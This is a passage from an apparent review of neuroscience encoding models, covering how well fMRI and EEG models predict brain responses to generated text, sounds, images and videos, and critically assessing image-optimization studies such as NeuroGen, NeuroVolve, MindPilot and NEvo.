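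The method was worse at distinguishing similar regions. Three regions respond to places, and stories written for any one of them activated all three. The team generated new labels meant to activate one region and suppress the other two. This worked for the retrosplenial cortex with location names and, oddly, for the parahippocampal place area with unappetizing foods. The label for the occipital place area, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three.

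Antonello and colleagues also looked for text that would activate one of five regions in the language network while suppressing the others, and found none. They interpret this as evidence that the regions have the same function. It could also mean that the encoding models were too crude to capture a difference, as may have happened with the occipital place area.

To find out why some voxels failed, the team first checked the stories. The paragraphs matched their labels, and the encoding models did predict increases, so the writing didn't cause the failures. But the predicted size of the increase correlated only weakly with the measured size, averaging 0.19 across voxels. Each person had only 17 voxels, all chosen because their models performed well, so this figure is uncertain and probably lower than it would be for a broader selection. Still, it suggests that these models predicted the direction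 of a voxel's response to generated text much better than its size.

Agreement between two encoding models was a better guide. The models were built on different language models but fitted to the same recordings, and the more similarly they ranked phrases for a voxel, the more reliably the stories had the intended effect. This check needs no new scans, but models fitted to the same recordings can make the same mistake.

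Brain responses to text unlike the training stories were harder to predict, and such text activated its target less effectively, which matches the result for altered sentences. The experiment included no human-written stories on the same themes, so it can't show whether AI authorship itself reduces a model's accuracy.

### A Mandarin speech model and English listeners

*Real-World Unsupervised Models Generalize to Predict Brain Responses to Out-of-Distribution Stimuli* (ICML 2026) found that a network trained only on Mandarin speech accurately predicted brain responses to English. It also found that a network trained on video from cameras worn on infants' heads predicted adults' responses to pictures of objects. Both networks learned without labels. Across auditory and visual cortex, networks trained this way on real-world recordings outperformed networks trained with labels. The study attributes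 the advantage to the kind of data rather than the amount of data or the network's design.

Only the feature extractor was limited to Mandarin. If the team fitted the regression from features to brain responses in the usual way, it was fitted on responses to English and tested only on new English recordings. In that case, the result shows that features learned from one language are useful for another. This is encouraging for generated speech, since a feature extractor may not need training on a particular kind of voice. But when encoding models failed on unusually vivid photographs, the regression was more likely the cause, and the Mandarin result doesn't show whether the regression generalizes. A stricter test would fit the regression on responses to one language and apply it to another.

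*Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) had already compared languages by training versions of the speech network wav2vec 2.0 on French, English or Mandarin and comparing them with fMRI from speakers of each language. The infant video result extends the idea to vision, where the change is from a baby's view of a room to tidy pictures of single objects.

### Sounds matched to a model's features

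Researchers often test models of hearing on small sets of natural sounds. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), for example, used fMRI responses from two groups, of 8 and 20 people, to the same 165 two-second clips. In natural sounds, many properties occur together. Speech has a characteristic rhythm and pitch pattern as well as words, so a model that represents only the rhythm may predict activity in a region that responds to the words.

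In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) tested encoding models by synthesizing a sound that matched a natural sound on the model's features but was otherwise unconstrained. The model must predict the same response to both sounds. If the brain responds differently to them, the model is incomplete, even if it predicts responses to natural sounds well.

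A later study of humans and ferrets, *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, used the same approach. Its most detailed model described how a sound's energy varies over time and across frequencies. The study measured how far the responses differed with a normalized squared error. For responses $x$ to the natural sounds and $y$ to their matches, with bars for averages over sounds,

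$$\text{NSE} = \frac{\overline{(x-y)^2}}{\overline{x^2} + \overline{y^2} - 2\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}}.$$

The error, which is corrected for measurement noise, is 0 if each pair evokes identical responses and 1 if the two sets of responses are unrelated. In an example voxel from human primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, the error was 0.080. In a voxel outside the primary area it was 0.67, because natural speech and music evoked much stronger responses than their synthetic matches. Example voxels from ferrets had low errors both inside (0.084) and outside (0.13) the primary area.

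Human auditory cortex beyond the primary area therefore responds to properties of speech and music that these acoustic features leave out. A model limited to these features could still predict responses there well for natural recordings, but overestimate the response to a synthetic sound with the same acoustic statistics. The audio networks in current encoding models represent much more, but they may also leave out properties that this cortex responds to. None of the studies discussed here has tested this by measuring brain responses to sounds matched on those networks' features.

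None of these studies recorded responses to speech or music from a generative AI model either. The matched sounds are a poor substitute because the procedure that makes them preserves only what the acoustic model represents, whereas modern generators are trained to reproduce whole recordings. Any errors on generated audio may therefore be smaller than those on the matched sounds, but the areas outside primary auditory cortex are the obvious place to look for them.

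## Predicting EEG responses

Most tests so far have used fMRI. Most EEG encoding models for pictures were trained on a single dataset, THINGS-EEG2, so their accuracy is much better known for ordinary photographs than for anything else.

### A new photograph every 200 milliseconds

Ten people took part in THINGS-EEG2. Each saw 16,540 training photographs four times, ten for each of 1,654 kinds of object. The test set has one photograph for each of 200 other kinds of object, and each person saw each one 80 times. A new photograph appeared every 200 milliseconds.

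Every test on this dataset therefore holds out whole kinds of object, much like the fMRI test that withheld animals. But the test pictures are the same sort of photograph as the training pictures and are shown at the same pace. The pace matters because the response to each picture lasts longer than 200 milliseconds and overlaps with responses to the next one or two. A model trained on this rapid stream may predict responses less well when someone looks at a generated image for several seconds.

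In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on these recordings, each using a different vision network. They scored the models at 17 electrodes over the back of the head. Correlations with the test responses averaged 0.28 to 0.34 between 60 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, with a peak near 0.6 at about 100 milliseconds. The lower noise ceiling was 0.39, so the models appear to perform almost as well as noise in the recordings allows.

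They are much further from perfect than that. If the ceiling is the correlation between two averages of 40 presentations, as it was for Rong and colleagues, the noise formulas given earlier imply that signal makes up about 1.6% of the variance in a single presentation. A perfect model's predictions would then correlate at about 0.75 with the average of 80 presentations, but only 0.13 with a single presentation.

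| | Average of 80 presentations | One presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Best of the nine models | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The best model's normalized score is therefore about 0.45 as a ratio of correlations, or a fifth of explainable variance. This figure is rough because it treats all electrodes and moments alike. Averaging is a sensible way to study the response that recurs across viewings, but a score of 0.34 is weak evidence of how closely a prediction would match the EEG from a single viewing.

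### Why very different networks score alike

Eight of the nine models scored between 0.31 and 0.34. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.331, and DINOv2, a much newer model trained without labels, reached 0.337. Scores varied more from person to person (standard deviation of about 0.04) than among these eight models.

If the calculation above is roughly right, the models leave too much signal unexplained for the noise ceiling to be why they tie. They more likely tie because they all represent the simple visual properties that dominate the early response. *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026) compared five sets of features, each with 768 numbers per picture. At two electrodes over visual cortex, between 60 and 100 milliseconds, Gabor features predicted the response about as well as features from a deep network did. Gabor features only describe how strongly each part of a picture contains stripes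 of a given orientation and fineness. A model can therefore score well near the moment when accuracy peaks without any information about what the picture shows.

Li and colleagues also suspect that EEG reflects edges and textures more than meaning. They add that their method may have helped simpler networks, because it compresses each network's features before the regression.

Networks that predict EEG responses to photographs equally well may not do so for other images. In the fMRI test with gratings, noise and words, the networks' accuracy differed much more than it did on photographs. No comparable EEG test appears to exist, so there is little basis for choosing among these networks to predict EEG responses to unusual images.

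### What descriptions and more data add

The meaning of a picture matters more later in the response. Rong and colleagues also built a model that combined vision features with language features from GPT-4V's descriptions of the pictures. It predicted EEG better than either set of features alone in all ten people. Its advantage over the vision model was largest 365 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and at electrodes towards the back of the head on both sides.

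The team then varied the text. Full descriptions improved predictions more than object labels such as a dog's breed. Nouns and adjectives each helped on their own, but verbs didn't, perhaps because photographs of single objects contain little action. Descriptions assigned to the wrong pictures gave no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the descriptions' content and not from the extra features. For a generated image, the later part of the prediction therefore depends on whether the description captures what is odd about the image, such as a sixth finger that the label "hand" would leave out.

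Larger vision networks are unlikely to improve predictions much. Gokce and colleagues compared more than 600 networks on eight datasets of responses to pictures, including two EEG datasets. As pretraining increased, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and differences between architectures shrank. Accuracy levelled off at a lower value for EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) than for fMRI, even after correction for noise.

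Each doubling of the brain recordings used to fit the map from features to brain responses raised accuracy by about the same amount. Adjusting the vision network itself to brain data gave smaller gains. These often carried over to other datasets, but the adjustment slightly lowered accuracy on the noisier THINGS-EEG1. All these results are for held-out pictures from the same datasets, so they don't establish that more recordings would help with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

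### High scores without information about the picture

Some recent EEG models have much higher published scores than the nine above, largely because of how researchers calculate them. Almost any picture evokes a similar sequence of peaks and troughs. When researchers correlate a whole predicted waveform with the recorded one, this shared shape raises a model's score even if the model predicts the same waveform for every picture.

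Zou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *SENSA*, measured how well EEG responses can be predicted without knowing which picture a person saw. They used each person's average response to the training pictures as the prediction for all 200 test pictures, which scored 0.66. Their own model scored 0.68, and still scored 0.64 when they paired its predictions with the wrong pictures.

They therefore also report a residual score, which is the correlation between $\hat{y}-m$ and $y-m$, where $m$ is the person's average response to the training pictures. Predicting the average waveform for every picture scores zero by design. SENSA scored 0.20 with the right pictures and almost exactly zero with the wrong ones, so its predictions contain information about individual pictures. An ensemble of three models reached 0.21.

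Ridge regression, a simple linear model, came close when it used SENSA's features, with a residual score of 0.185. Concept2Brain, the best of the earlier generative models that the team retrained, scored 0.062. As with films, good features seem to matter more than a complicated mapping from features to brain responses.

In *ViBE*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a whole-waveform correlation of 0.635 on THINGS-EEG2, slightly below what Zou and colleagues got from the average waveform on similarly processed recordings. ViBE may still predict real differences between pictures, but this score can't establish that it does.

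### New people and cheaper equipment

Models seem to transfer poorly to new people when scored on the whole waveform. When Xu and colleagues applied a model trained on one person to another, its correlation fell from 0.635 to 0.295. Training on nine people and testing on the tenth raised it to 0.445, with no calibration data from the new person. Much of the loss in correlation could come from the shape of the average waveform, which differs between people for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as head anatomy.

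The SENSA results make it possible to separate the two. Zou and colleagues trained a model on nine people and calibrated it to the tenth with 400 training pictures, each shown four times, which they say takes about ten minutes to record. The score in the last column below is computed after subtracting the predictions' average over the test pictures from the predictions, and the recordings' average from the recordings, so any error in the average waveform doesn't affect it.

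| Data from the new person | Whole waveform | Residual | Differences between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.14 (implied) |
| Average of 400 responses | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 400 responses matched to their pictures | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| All 16,540 pictures, separate model | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The first entry in the last column is implied because adding an average waveform changes every prediction by the same amount, which does not affect this score. By this measure, a model with no data from a person keeps about two thirds of the accuracy of a model trained on that person's full recordings, and calibration raises this to almost four fifths. The residual score of 0.04 without calibration therefore makes transfer look worse than it is. The last column is more relevant for ranking pictures by their predicted response.

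The other nine people's recordings were essential, since a ridge regression trained only on the new person's 400 pictures had a residual score of 0.03. The ten-minute figure is somewhat optimistic, because the noise correction used all of the new person's training recordings, and a real user would have only ten minutes of data to estimate it from.

The team also trained and tested SENSA on Alljoined-1.6M, a dataset of 20 people recorded with 32 electrodes to evaluate affordable equipment. With full training data, the residual score was 0.08, compared with about 0.2 on THINGS-EEG2. For new people, it was 0.01 without calibration and 0.04 after calibration with 400 pictures. Because this model was trained separately on Alljoined recordings, the results show that prediction is harder with these recordings but don't test whether a model trained on one system works on another.

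### Optimizing images against simulated EEG

MindPilot uses an EEG encoding model to search for images, as other systems do with fMRI models. The user chooses a target brain response, and the system looks for an image that would evoke it. If $g$ predicts the EEG for an image $u$, $f$ converts EEG into features, and $y$ holds the features of the target response, the system looks for

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \cos\big(f(g(u)),\, y\big).$$

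In the simplest version, Li and colleagues search a pool of 600 photographs. The system starts with ten at random, predicts the EEG for each and scores how closely the features of that EEG match the target. High-scoring photographs and those that resemble them become more likely to be chosen in the next round. Another version makes new images by mixing the CLIP features of high-scoring images and passing the result to an image generator. A statistical model fitted to the scores so far estimates which change to the features would raise the score further.

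In the simulated search, average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random photographs to 0.85 in the best round. For two of the ten simulated participants, however, random photographs already scored 0.88 and 0.85, so a high score doesn't always mean the search found something close to the target. The team had also trained $f$ on simulated EEG, from which pictures were easier to identify than from real EEG. The result shows that the search can find what the model predicts, but not whether the prediction is right.

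A control experiment on generated images reveals another weakness. The team compared images guided by EEG features with images guided directly by the target picture and images with no useful guidance.

| What guided the generator | EEG similarity to target | Image similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| EEG features | 0.546 | 0.707 |
| The target picture | 0.544 | 0.784 |

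Guiding generation with the target picture produced images that looked more like it, but their EEG scores were no higher. EEG scores also varied by only about 0.02 in total. Quite different images can evidently have nearly the same predicted EEG, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

Li and colleagues then ran two experiments with ten participants. In one, each person memorized a target picture for a minute, then viewed a series of images for five seconds each. The person's measured EEG, instead of the model's predictions, determined which images came next. Participants also rated how similar each image was to the target, and their average rating rose over ten rounds. The ratings correlated positively with similarity scores calculated from the EEG, but only after the team excluded four people for poor recordings, leaving six. They documented no numerical threshold for exclusion. They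 also describe no comparison with random or shuffled feedback, so some of the rise in ratings could have come from participants expecting the images to improve.

The other experiment tried to make people feel more positive, using their ratings to guide the choice of images. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because EEG provided no feedback, this result does not test the EEG model.

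Neither experiment tested the encoding model on the images it had helped select. Such a test would require showing people images optimized in simulation and comparing their EEG responses with the model's predictions.

### Unfamiliar pictures, text and sound

No published study appears to have compared an EEG encoding model's predictions with measured responses to ordinary AI-generated images, speech or music. In *Concept2Brain*, Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing such a model on unfamiliar material. They trained it on EEG from 88 people who had viewed 360 photographs of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant scenes. The model uses CLIP features to predict a separate waveform for each person.

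Most held-out photographs had correlations above 0.6, but these scores cover the whole waveform and so have the problem described above. A test on another laboratory's recordings is more informative because it uses the difference between responses to faces and cars, which cancels the waveform they share. In those recordings, 40 new people viewed 40 faces and 40 cars. Faces normally evoke a stronger negative voltage than cars at the back of the head about 170 to 200 milliseconds after they appear. The model predicted this effect, and the predicted and measured differences correlated at 0.91 across electrodes. This is good evidence that a large, well-known effect carries over to new people and equipment. However, neighbouring electrodes record much of the same signal, and the test is only one contrast between two averages, so a model could pass it without predicting which face evokes the larger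 response.

Comparisons across individual pictures gave weaker results. For 720 pictures of objects, the strongest correlations over the time course between predicted EEG and measured fMRI were −0.21 in primary visual cortex and −0.37 in a face-selective region, or about 4% and 13% of the variance. A negative sign is expected in the face region, where stronger activity goes with a more negative voltage. fMRI and EEG measure different things, so even perfect EEG predictions would not correlate perfectly with fMRI. For 1,078 unfamiliar emotional pictures, the size of the predicted late response correlated at 0.23 with people's arousal ratings. That agrees with earlier EEG findings, but the test did not compare the predictions with EEG recorded for those pictures.

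Concept2Brain also accepts text because it uses CLIP. It predicted larger late responses to descriptions of emotional scenes than to descriptions of neutral ones, and to a statement about the harms of climate change than to one about reducing it. No EEG was recorded for these texts, and the model was trained only on responses to pictures. Its output is therefore closer to a prediction of the response to seeing the scene than to reading the sentence. Santos-Mayo and colleagues advise users to be particularly cautious with text and to look for supporting evidence elsewhere.

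The closest test for sound used MEG, fMRI and implanted electrodes instead of EEG. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025) combined MEG and fMRI in a model of responses to speech, then predicted signals from electrodes implanted in new people who listened to a new podcast. With equal amounts of training data from the implanted electrodes, predictions based on the model's estimates of brain activity outperformed a linear model fitted directly to features of the speech. This result is encouraging for transfer to new listeners and another recording method, but the podcast was ordinary human speech, and implanted electrodes pick up far less noise than scalp electrodes.

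## Images and videos optimized to drive a brain region

MindPilot's search produced images that scored highly on its EEG model, but the team never compared the model's predictions for those images with recorded EEG. At least two laboratories have made this kind of comparison with fMRI, optimizing images against an encoding model and then scanning people as they viewed them.

The search is a loop:

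1. The researchers choose a target, usually the average predicted response of the voxels in one brain region.
2. The system produces candidate images, starting from noise, a photograph or a text prompt.
3. The encoding model predicts the target's response to each candidate.
4. The system changes the candidates in ways that should raise the prediction, and returns to step 3.
5. When the prediction stops rising, the researchers keep the images with the highest scores.

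Systems differ mainly in what they change at the fourth step. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* changes the image directly. Its encoding model is a network followed by a weighted sum, so differentiating it gives the small change to the image that would raise the prediction fastest. The search starts from plain grey and makes 2,500 such changes. NeuroGen changes only the input to an image generator, so it can reach only images that the generator can make. *NEvo* is even more restricted because it changes only the wording of a prompt.

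### How the search selects errors

Suppose that 200 images all evoke the same response in a region. An encoding model will still give them different scores, because every prediction contains some error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the 200 will average 2.75. The model will therefore overestimate the response to the top-scoring image by 2.75 on average, and choosing that image will not increase the actual response.

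Real images differ in the responses they evoke, so a search usually finds some that evoke a stronger response than average. The next table uses the earlier case in which true responses and errors are independent and vary equally, here with a standard deviation of 1. All values are averages, measured from the mean of the pool.

| Images scored | Predicted response to the winner | True response to the winner | True response to the best image in the pool |
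|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A larger search finds better images, but the true response increases by only half as much as predicted. More generally, the true response to the best-scoring of $N$ images is on average $r\,m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true responses (0.71 in this example) and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $r$ were 0.3, the true response to the best-scoring of 200 images would average only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean.

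Halving every prediction would remove the exaggeration in this example, and ridge regression shrinks predictions. But the right amount of shrinkage for photographs may be wrong for images unlike them, which a step-by-step search can produce.

### Changes too small to see

Large errors can lie very close to an ordinary photograph. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, built encoding models of face-, body- and place-selective areas from 14 pretrained networks, using recordings from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For a photograph $x$, they looked for the small change $\delta$ that would move a voxel's predicted response the most:

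$$s = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left|\,g(f(x+\delta)) - g(f(x))\,\right|.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the linear map to the brain, and $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the change. The usual limit was 5, which is about 1.3% of the full range for each colour value if the change is spread evenly over the image. A pilot experiment suggested that people can't see a change of this size. The team ran nearly two million of these searches across all the models, regions, people and voxels.

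The standard networks gave unstable predictions even with a limit of 1. In one example, the model predicted that the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, would respond strongly to a photograph of a face. A barely visible change to the photograph pushed the prediction well outside the expected range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the shift depended on the specific pattern of the change. The usual encoding score did not reveal this instability, because the models were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs.

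A change designed for one standard network also had little effect on the predictions of models built from the others. If the change really altered the brain's response, other accurate models should have predicted that too, so most of these predicted shifts are probably errors specific to one model. But McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone viewing the altered photographs, so the photographs' effect on the brain is unmeasured.

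Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite such changes, made the predictions much steadier without a large loss of accuracy. The team then allowed larger changes, until each model's prediction had shifted by a fixed amount. With adversarially trained networks, the images changed visibly in ways that fitted the target area. Those meant to raise activity in the face area looked more face-like, and in those meant for the place area, people turned into background. These changes also shifted the predictions of other models, especially other adversarially trained ones. With standard networks, predictions shifted by the same amount without any meaningful change to the picture.

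The systems that researchers have tested in scanners all use standard networks, so they need other safeguards. The voxel-weighted study randomly crops, rotates and rescales the image at every step, which favours changes that still have an effect after these alterations. Systems built on image generators can't easily add arbitrary noise. These measures probably keep the search away from invisible patterns, but they can't correct a model that is wrong about visible content, such as one that overestimates the effect of bright colours.

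### From monkeys to people

Researchers first tested the method on neurons in animals. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) describes two monkey studies from 2019. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a deep network to synthesize images that controlled the firing of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. They could control the recording sites as a group and, to some extent, independently. Ponce and colleagues instead used the neurons' measured firing to choose the images for each new round. This approach avoids the errors of an encoding model but requires many repeated measurements, which are hard to obtain during an fMRI scan.

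The voxel-weighted study applied the first approach to people. Its encoding models learned from two hours of film clips, and it targeted five regions: V3, an early visual area; the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects; the fusiform face area; the extrastriate body area; and the retrosplenial complex, which responds to scenes. The goal was to activate each region more than the others. If $f(x)$ holds the network's features for image $x$, $z_R$ the standardized regression weights for region $R$, and $\bar z$ the average of those weights over the five regions, the search maximizes

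$$s_R(x) = \frac{(z_R-\bar z)^\top f(x)}{\|z_R-\bar z\|}.$$

Subtracting $\bar z$ removes features that activate all five regions.

In the first scanning experiment, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to those made for the other regions, in both people whose results are reported. The difference was significant for the face, body and scene regions in one person, but only for the face region in the other. These tests used a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of regions, so one significant result is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because if every set of images were equally effective, each region would have a one in five chance of responding most to its own set. Assuming the regions are independent, the chance of at least four of the five doing so in one person would be less than 1%.

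A second experiment tested whether the images work for other people. The researchers averaged the predictions for four people, synthesized new images, and showed them to four others. V3, the face area and the body area all responded significantly more to their own images, with responses about as large as in the first experiment. The scene region's difference was in the expected direction but wasn't significant. Only the lateral occipital area didn't show the expected difference. Faces, bodies and buildings are all objects, so the images made for other regions may have activated it just as well, though the study didn't test this explanation.

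These results can't show how much of the predicted gain was real. Dividing by the length of the weight vector puts $s_R$ in arbitrary units, so its size can't be compared with a measured response. The synthesized images were also compared only with one another, so they may have activated the face area no more than a good photograph of a face would have.

### NeuroGen against the best photographs

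Gu and colleagues included that comparison when they tested NeuroGen, which combines an encoding model with BigGAN, an older image generator. NeuroGen first generates 100 random images for each of 1,000 object categories and picks the categories with the highest average predictions. It then adjusts the random input that determines how the image looks within each chosen category.

The team averaged encoding models of the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, then scanned six new people. For each of three target regions, the new participants saw the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 72,000, and 40 with predictions close to average. They also saw 40 synthesized images with high predicted responses and 40 with predictions close to average.

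| Target region | High predictions against average ones | Synthesized images against photographs, both with high predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | Higher response for both photographs and synthesized images | No significant difference |
| Extrastriate body area | Higher response for both | No significant difference |
| Visual word form area | Higher response for both | Photographs evoked the higher response |

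The model therefore correctly distinguished images that strongly activate a region from average ones, in new people and for both photographs and synthesized images. But the synthesized images did not activate any of the three target regions measurably more than the best existing photographs did. In the word area, this may be due to the generator, since BigGAN makes pictures of objects and is poor at producing legible text. In the other two regions, six people are too few to rule out a small advantage for synthesized images.

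Some regions that weren't targets did respond more to synthesized images than to the best photographs. A face-selective area in the anterior temporal lobe did so in two sessions, and a body-selective area in the fusiform gyrus did so in the first. Another face-selective area and a second word area responded more to the photographs. Optimizing an image for one region can evidently change the response in related regions in ways the target score doesn't reflect.

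Gu and colleagues also found that the difference in brain response between high and average images was larger in people for whom the encoding model was more accurate. The two measures overlap, so this is not clear evidence that a better model gives better control. The team calculated accuracy from the same session's images, including the high and average ones, so a stronger response to the high images would by itself raise the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Noisy recordings would also lower both measures.

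For the second session, the team built a model of each person from their first-session recordings and used it to synthesize images meant to activate that person's face area. These images evoked somewhat stronger responses there than images made for other people, but the difference wasn't significant. Personalization worked better in face regions further along the visual pathway.

The recordings also allow a rare comparison of encoding accuracy on photographs and generated images. The averaged model was slightly more accurate on photographs, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). In *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022) found no sign of a difference (p = 0.96) using a different model, which combines the predictions for the eight original participants with weights fitted to the new person's responses.

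This is encouraging, since the models of the eight original participants were trained only on photographs. However, the 2022 study fitted its personal weights partly to responses to synthesized images, which may have helped with the second result. The two kinds of image also weren't matched in content. Both sets mixed images chosen to produce strong or average responses in face, body and word areas. A model could therefore predict much of the variation from each image's general category, even if it missed finer differences between images. The result is also weak evidence about newer generators, whose images differ greatly from BigGAN's.

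### Raising and lowering activity in the amygdala

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), the successor to NeuroGen, replaces the old generator with a diffusion model. The method converts a photograph into 16 lists of 768 numbers that describe its content, then adjusts these numbers to raise or lower a predicted brain response. The diffusion model turns the result into an image. Because the encoding model predicts the response directly from the numbers, the search doesn't have to generate an image at every step. The generated image may lose some of the predicted effect, however, so a second encoding model scores it.

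For the scanning experiment, the team chose the amygdala, a structure below the cortex that is involved in emotion. From a pool of 72,000 photographs, they selected the 65 with the highest predicted amygdala response, the 65 with the lowest, and 65 with a predicted response close to zero. They then made two new images from each of the near-zero photographs, one meant to raise the response and one meant to lower it. Six new people saw all 325 images twice.

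| Comparison | Measured amygdala response | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High photographs against neutral ones | Higher | <0.001 |
| High synthesized images against neutral photographs | Higher | <0.001 |
| Low photographs against neutral ones | Lower | 0.002 |
| Low synthesized images against neutral photographs | Lower, not significant | 0.088 |
| High synthesized images against high photographs | No significant difference | 0.87 |
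| Low synthesized images against low photographs | No significant difference | 0.74 |

"Neutral" here means only that the predicted response was close to zero.

The encoding model worked well enough to separate the groups. The test statistics imply that the five conditions explained about a third of the variation in the average response to each image, a useful result for a small, noisy structure in people the model had never seen. As with NeuroGen, though, the synthesized images were no better than the best photographs. The model also raised activity more clearly than it lowered it. Tuckute and colleagues similarly raised activity in the language network with altered sentences but failed to reduce it.

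None of these scanning studies appears to report the measured gain as a fraction of the predicted gain. They show that encoding models can often predict the direction of a change in response, but not how much optimization exaggerates its size. A better experiment would put predicted and measured responses on the same scale and include photographs across the full range of predictions. Researchers could then check whether synthesized images fall further below their predicted responses than photographs do.

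Even when the amygdala responded similarly to synthesized images and photographs, other brain regions often responded differently. Chen and colleagues compared responses in 378 regions and found significant differences in 78 for the high images and 84 for the low ones. In both comparisons, several intermediate visual areas, including V4, responded more to the synthesized images, possibly because of the images' bright colours and textures. Areas that process motion and bodies responded more to the photographs in both.

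These differences show that two images can match in their predicted response in one region and still evoke different responses across much of the brain. They don't establish a general response to AI-generated images, because the photographs contained more whole bodies, groups of people and actions, and this difference in content could explain much of the result.

### When the only check is another model

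NeuroVolve's results for visual areas come from model predictions rather than new scans. The encoding model that guides the search uses features from BLIP-Diffusion, and a second model uses features from CLIP. For most people and regions, the second model predicted stronger responses to the best synthesized images than to the best photographs. The two models' predictions also agreed for images designed to raise activity in one region while lowering it in another.

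Agreement between the models rules out some errors. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that the effects of tiny image changes rarely transfer between standard networks, so a second model should expose an image that exploits such a change. It is much less likely to expose a mistake both models share. NeuroVolve's two models were both trained on the same eight people's responses to one collection of photographs, and both use networks trained to connect pictures with language. If bright colours usually accompany a certain kind of object in those photographs, both models may predict a response to the colours when the object actually causes it.

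In the earlier example, the winner among 200 images had a predicted response of 3.88 but a true response of 1.94. A second, equally accurate model that shares half of its error variance with the first would predict 2.91 for that image on average. It would appear to confirm three quarters of the original prediction, although the true response was only half of what the first model predicted.

The NeuroVolve team used its second model both to select images and to score them. The model ranked 1,000 synthesized images for each person and region, and the team then compared its predictions for the top 100 with its predictions for the top photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not independent validation and that their search may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images.

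NeuroVolve also claims that its synthesized images reflect individual preferences, which can be partly checked against measured responses to existing photographs. The researchers tested whether two people whose most activating photographs looked alike also received similar synthesized images. When they ranked the photographs with the second encoding model, the correlation across six regions was 0.40. When they used measured fMRI responses instead, it fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant. In the fusiform face area, it fell from 0.80 to 0.58 but remained significant. Noise in the recordings would lower the correlations based on measured responses, so the drop doesn't disprove the claim, but the evidence for individual preferences is much stronger in the face area than elsewhere.

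A second model can still help find failures. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested images from BrainACTIV with an encoding model based on DINO, a vision network trained without captions. BrainACTIV changes an image by moving its CLIP features along one direction to raise a region's predicted activity and in the opposite direction to lower it. In four of the seven regions where BrainACTIV was meant to lower activity, the DINO-based model predicted an increase.

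Zhao and Wang's own system, Vis-Lens, learns separate targets for high and low activity. The DINO-based model predicted a decrease in all seven regions, of 0.07 to 0.82 standard deviations. This suggests Vis-Lens is better at suppression, but nobody has measured brain responses to its images. The DINO-based model is also fitted to the Natural Scenes Dataset, so it could share errors from those recordings.

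### Videos without new scans

NEvo extends the search to two-second videos. Its encoding model combines features from the video network V-JEPA 2 with brain responses to short clips. Each prompt combines preset options for attributes such as subject, lighting, camera movement and type of interaction. In every round, NEvo scores 20 prompts, keeps the best 30%, and makes new ones by swapping and randomly changing their attributes. It first uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then 200 to find the best way to animate it.

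The resulting videos' predicted activity was, on average, higher than that of about 99.8% of clips in a large collection of natural videos, and higher than about 95.8% of the predicted responses to clips that researchers use to locate these brain regions. The same encoding model guided the search and calculated these scores, and no one was scanned watching the videos. The results therefore show that the search effectively raises the model's prediction, but not that the videos would activate the brain more than natural clips.

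NEvo also found videos that match the known preferences of several brain regions: faces for a face area, scenes for a place area, and coherent motion for areas that process movement. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the team let each search vary only the attributes relevant to the region's known preferences. The searches could hardly have found an unexpected preference for an attribute that was fixed. The team did let the search vary all the attributes when studying a path from early visual cortex to areas involved in social perception. Along this path, the preferred videos changed from textures to moving bodies and then to people interacting, which is a more interesting prediction to test in a scanner.

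Videos generated at higher resolution also received higher predicted responses, even though the system converted every video to the same size and format before scoring it. People's brains may respond more to sharper videos, but without brain scans we can't tell how much of the increase is real. The same uncertainty would apply to comparisons between videos from different generators.

The NEvo team also made a video version of BrainDiVE, an earlier system that uses an encoding model's gradients to steer a diffusion model as it creates an image. Many of the resulting videos contained visual artifacts, and none reflected the target region's known preferences. Their predicted responses were below the average for natural videos. Luo, Henderson and colleagues designed BrainDiVE for still images, and the video results don't show that it fails on those. No published study appears to have scanned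 people viewing BrainDiVE's still images, so it is unknown how well they activate their target regions.

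## Repeating known brain-imaging experiments with predicted responses

NEvo's searches ended in faces for a face area and scenes for a place area, consistent with decades of brain-imaging results. Researchers can check for such known effects more directly by running an in-silico experiment, which repeats a published experiment with an encoding model in place of the participants.

Most of the experiments in question rest on a contrast, the difference between the average responses to two kinds of stimulus. The researchers give the model the original stimuli and calculate, for each point $v$ on the cortex,

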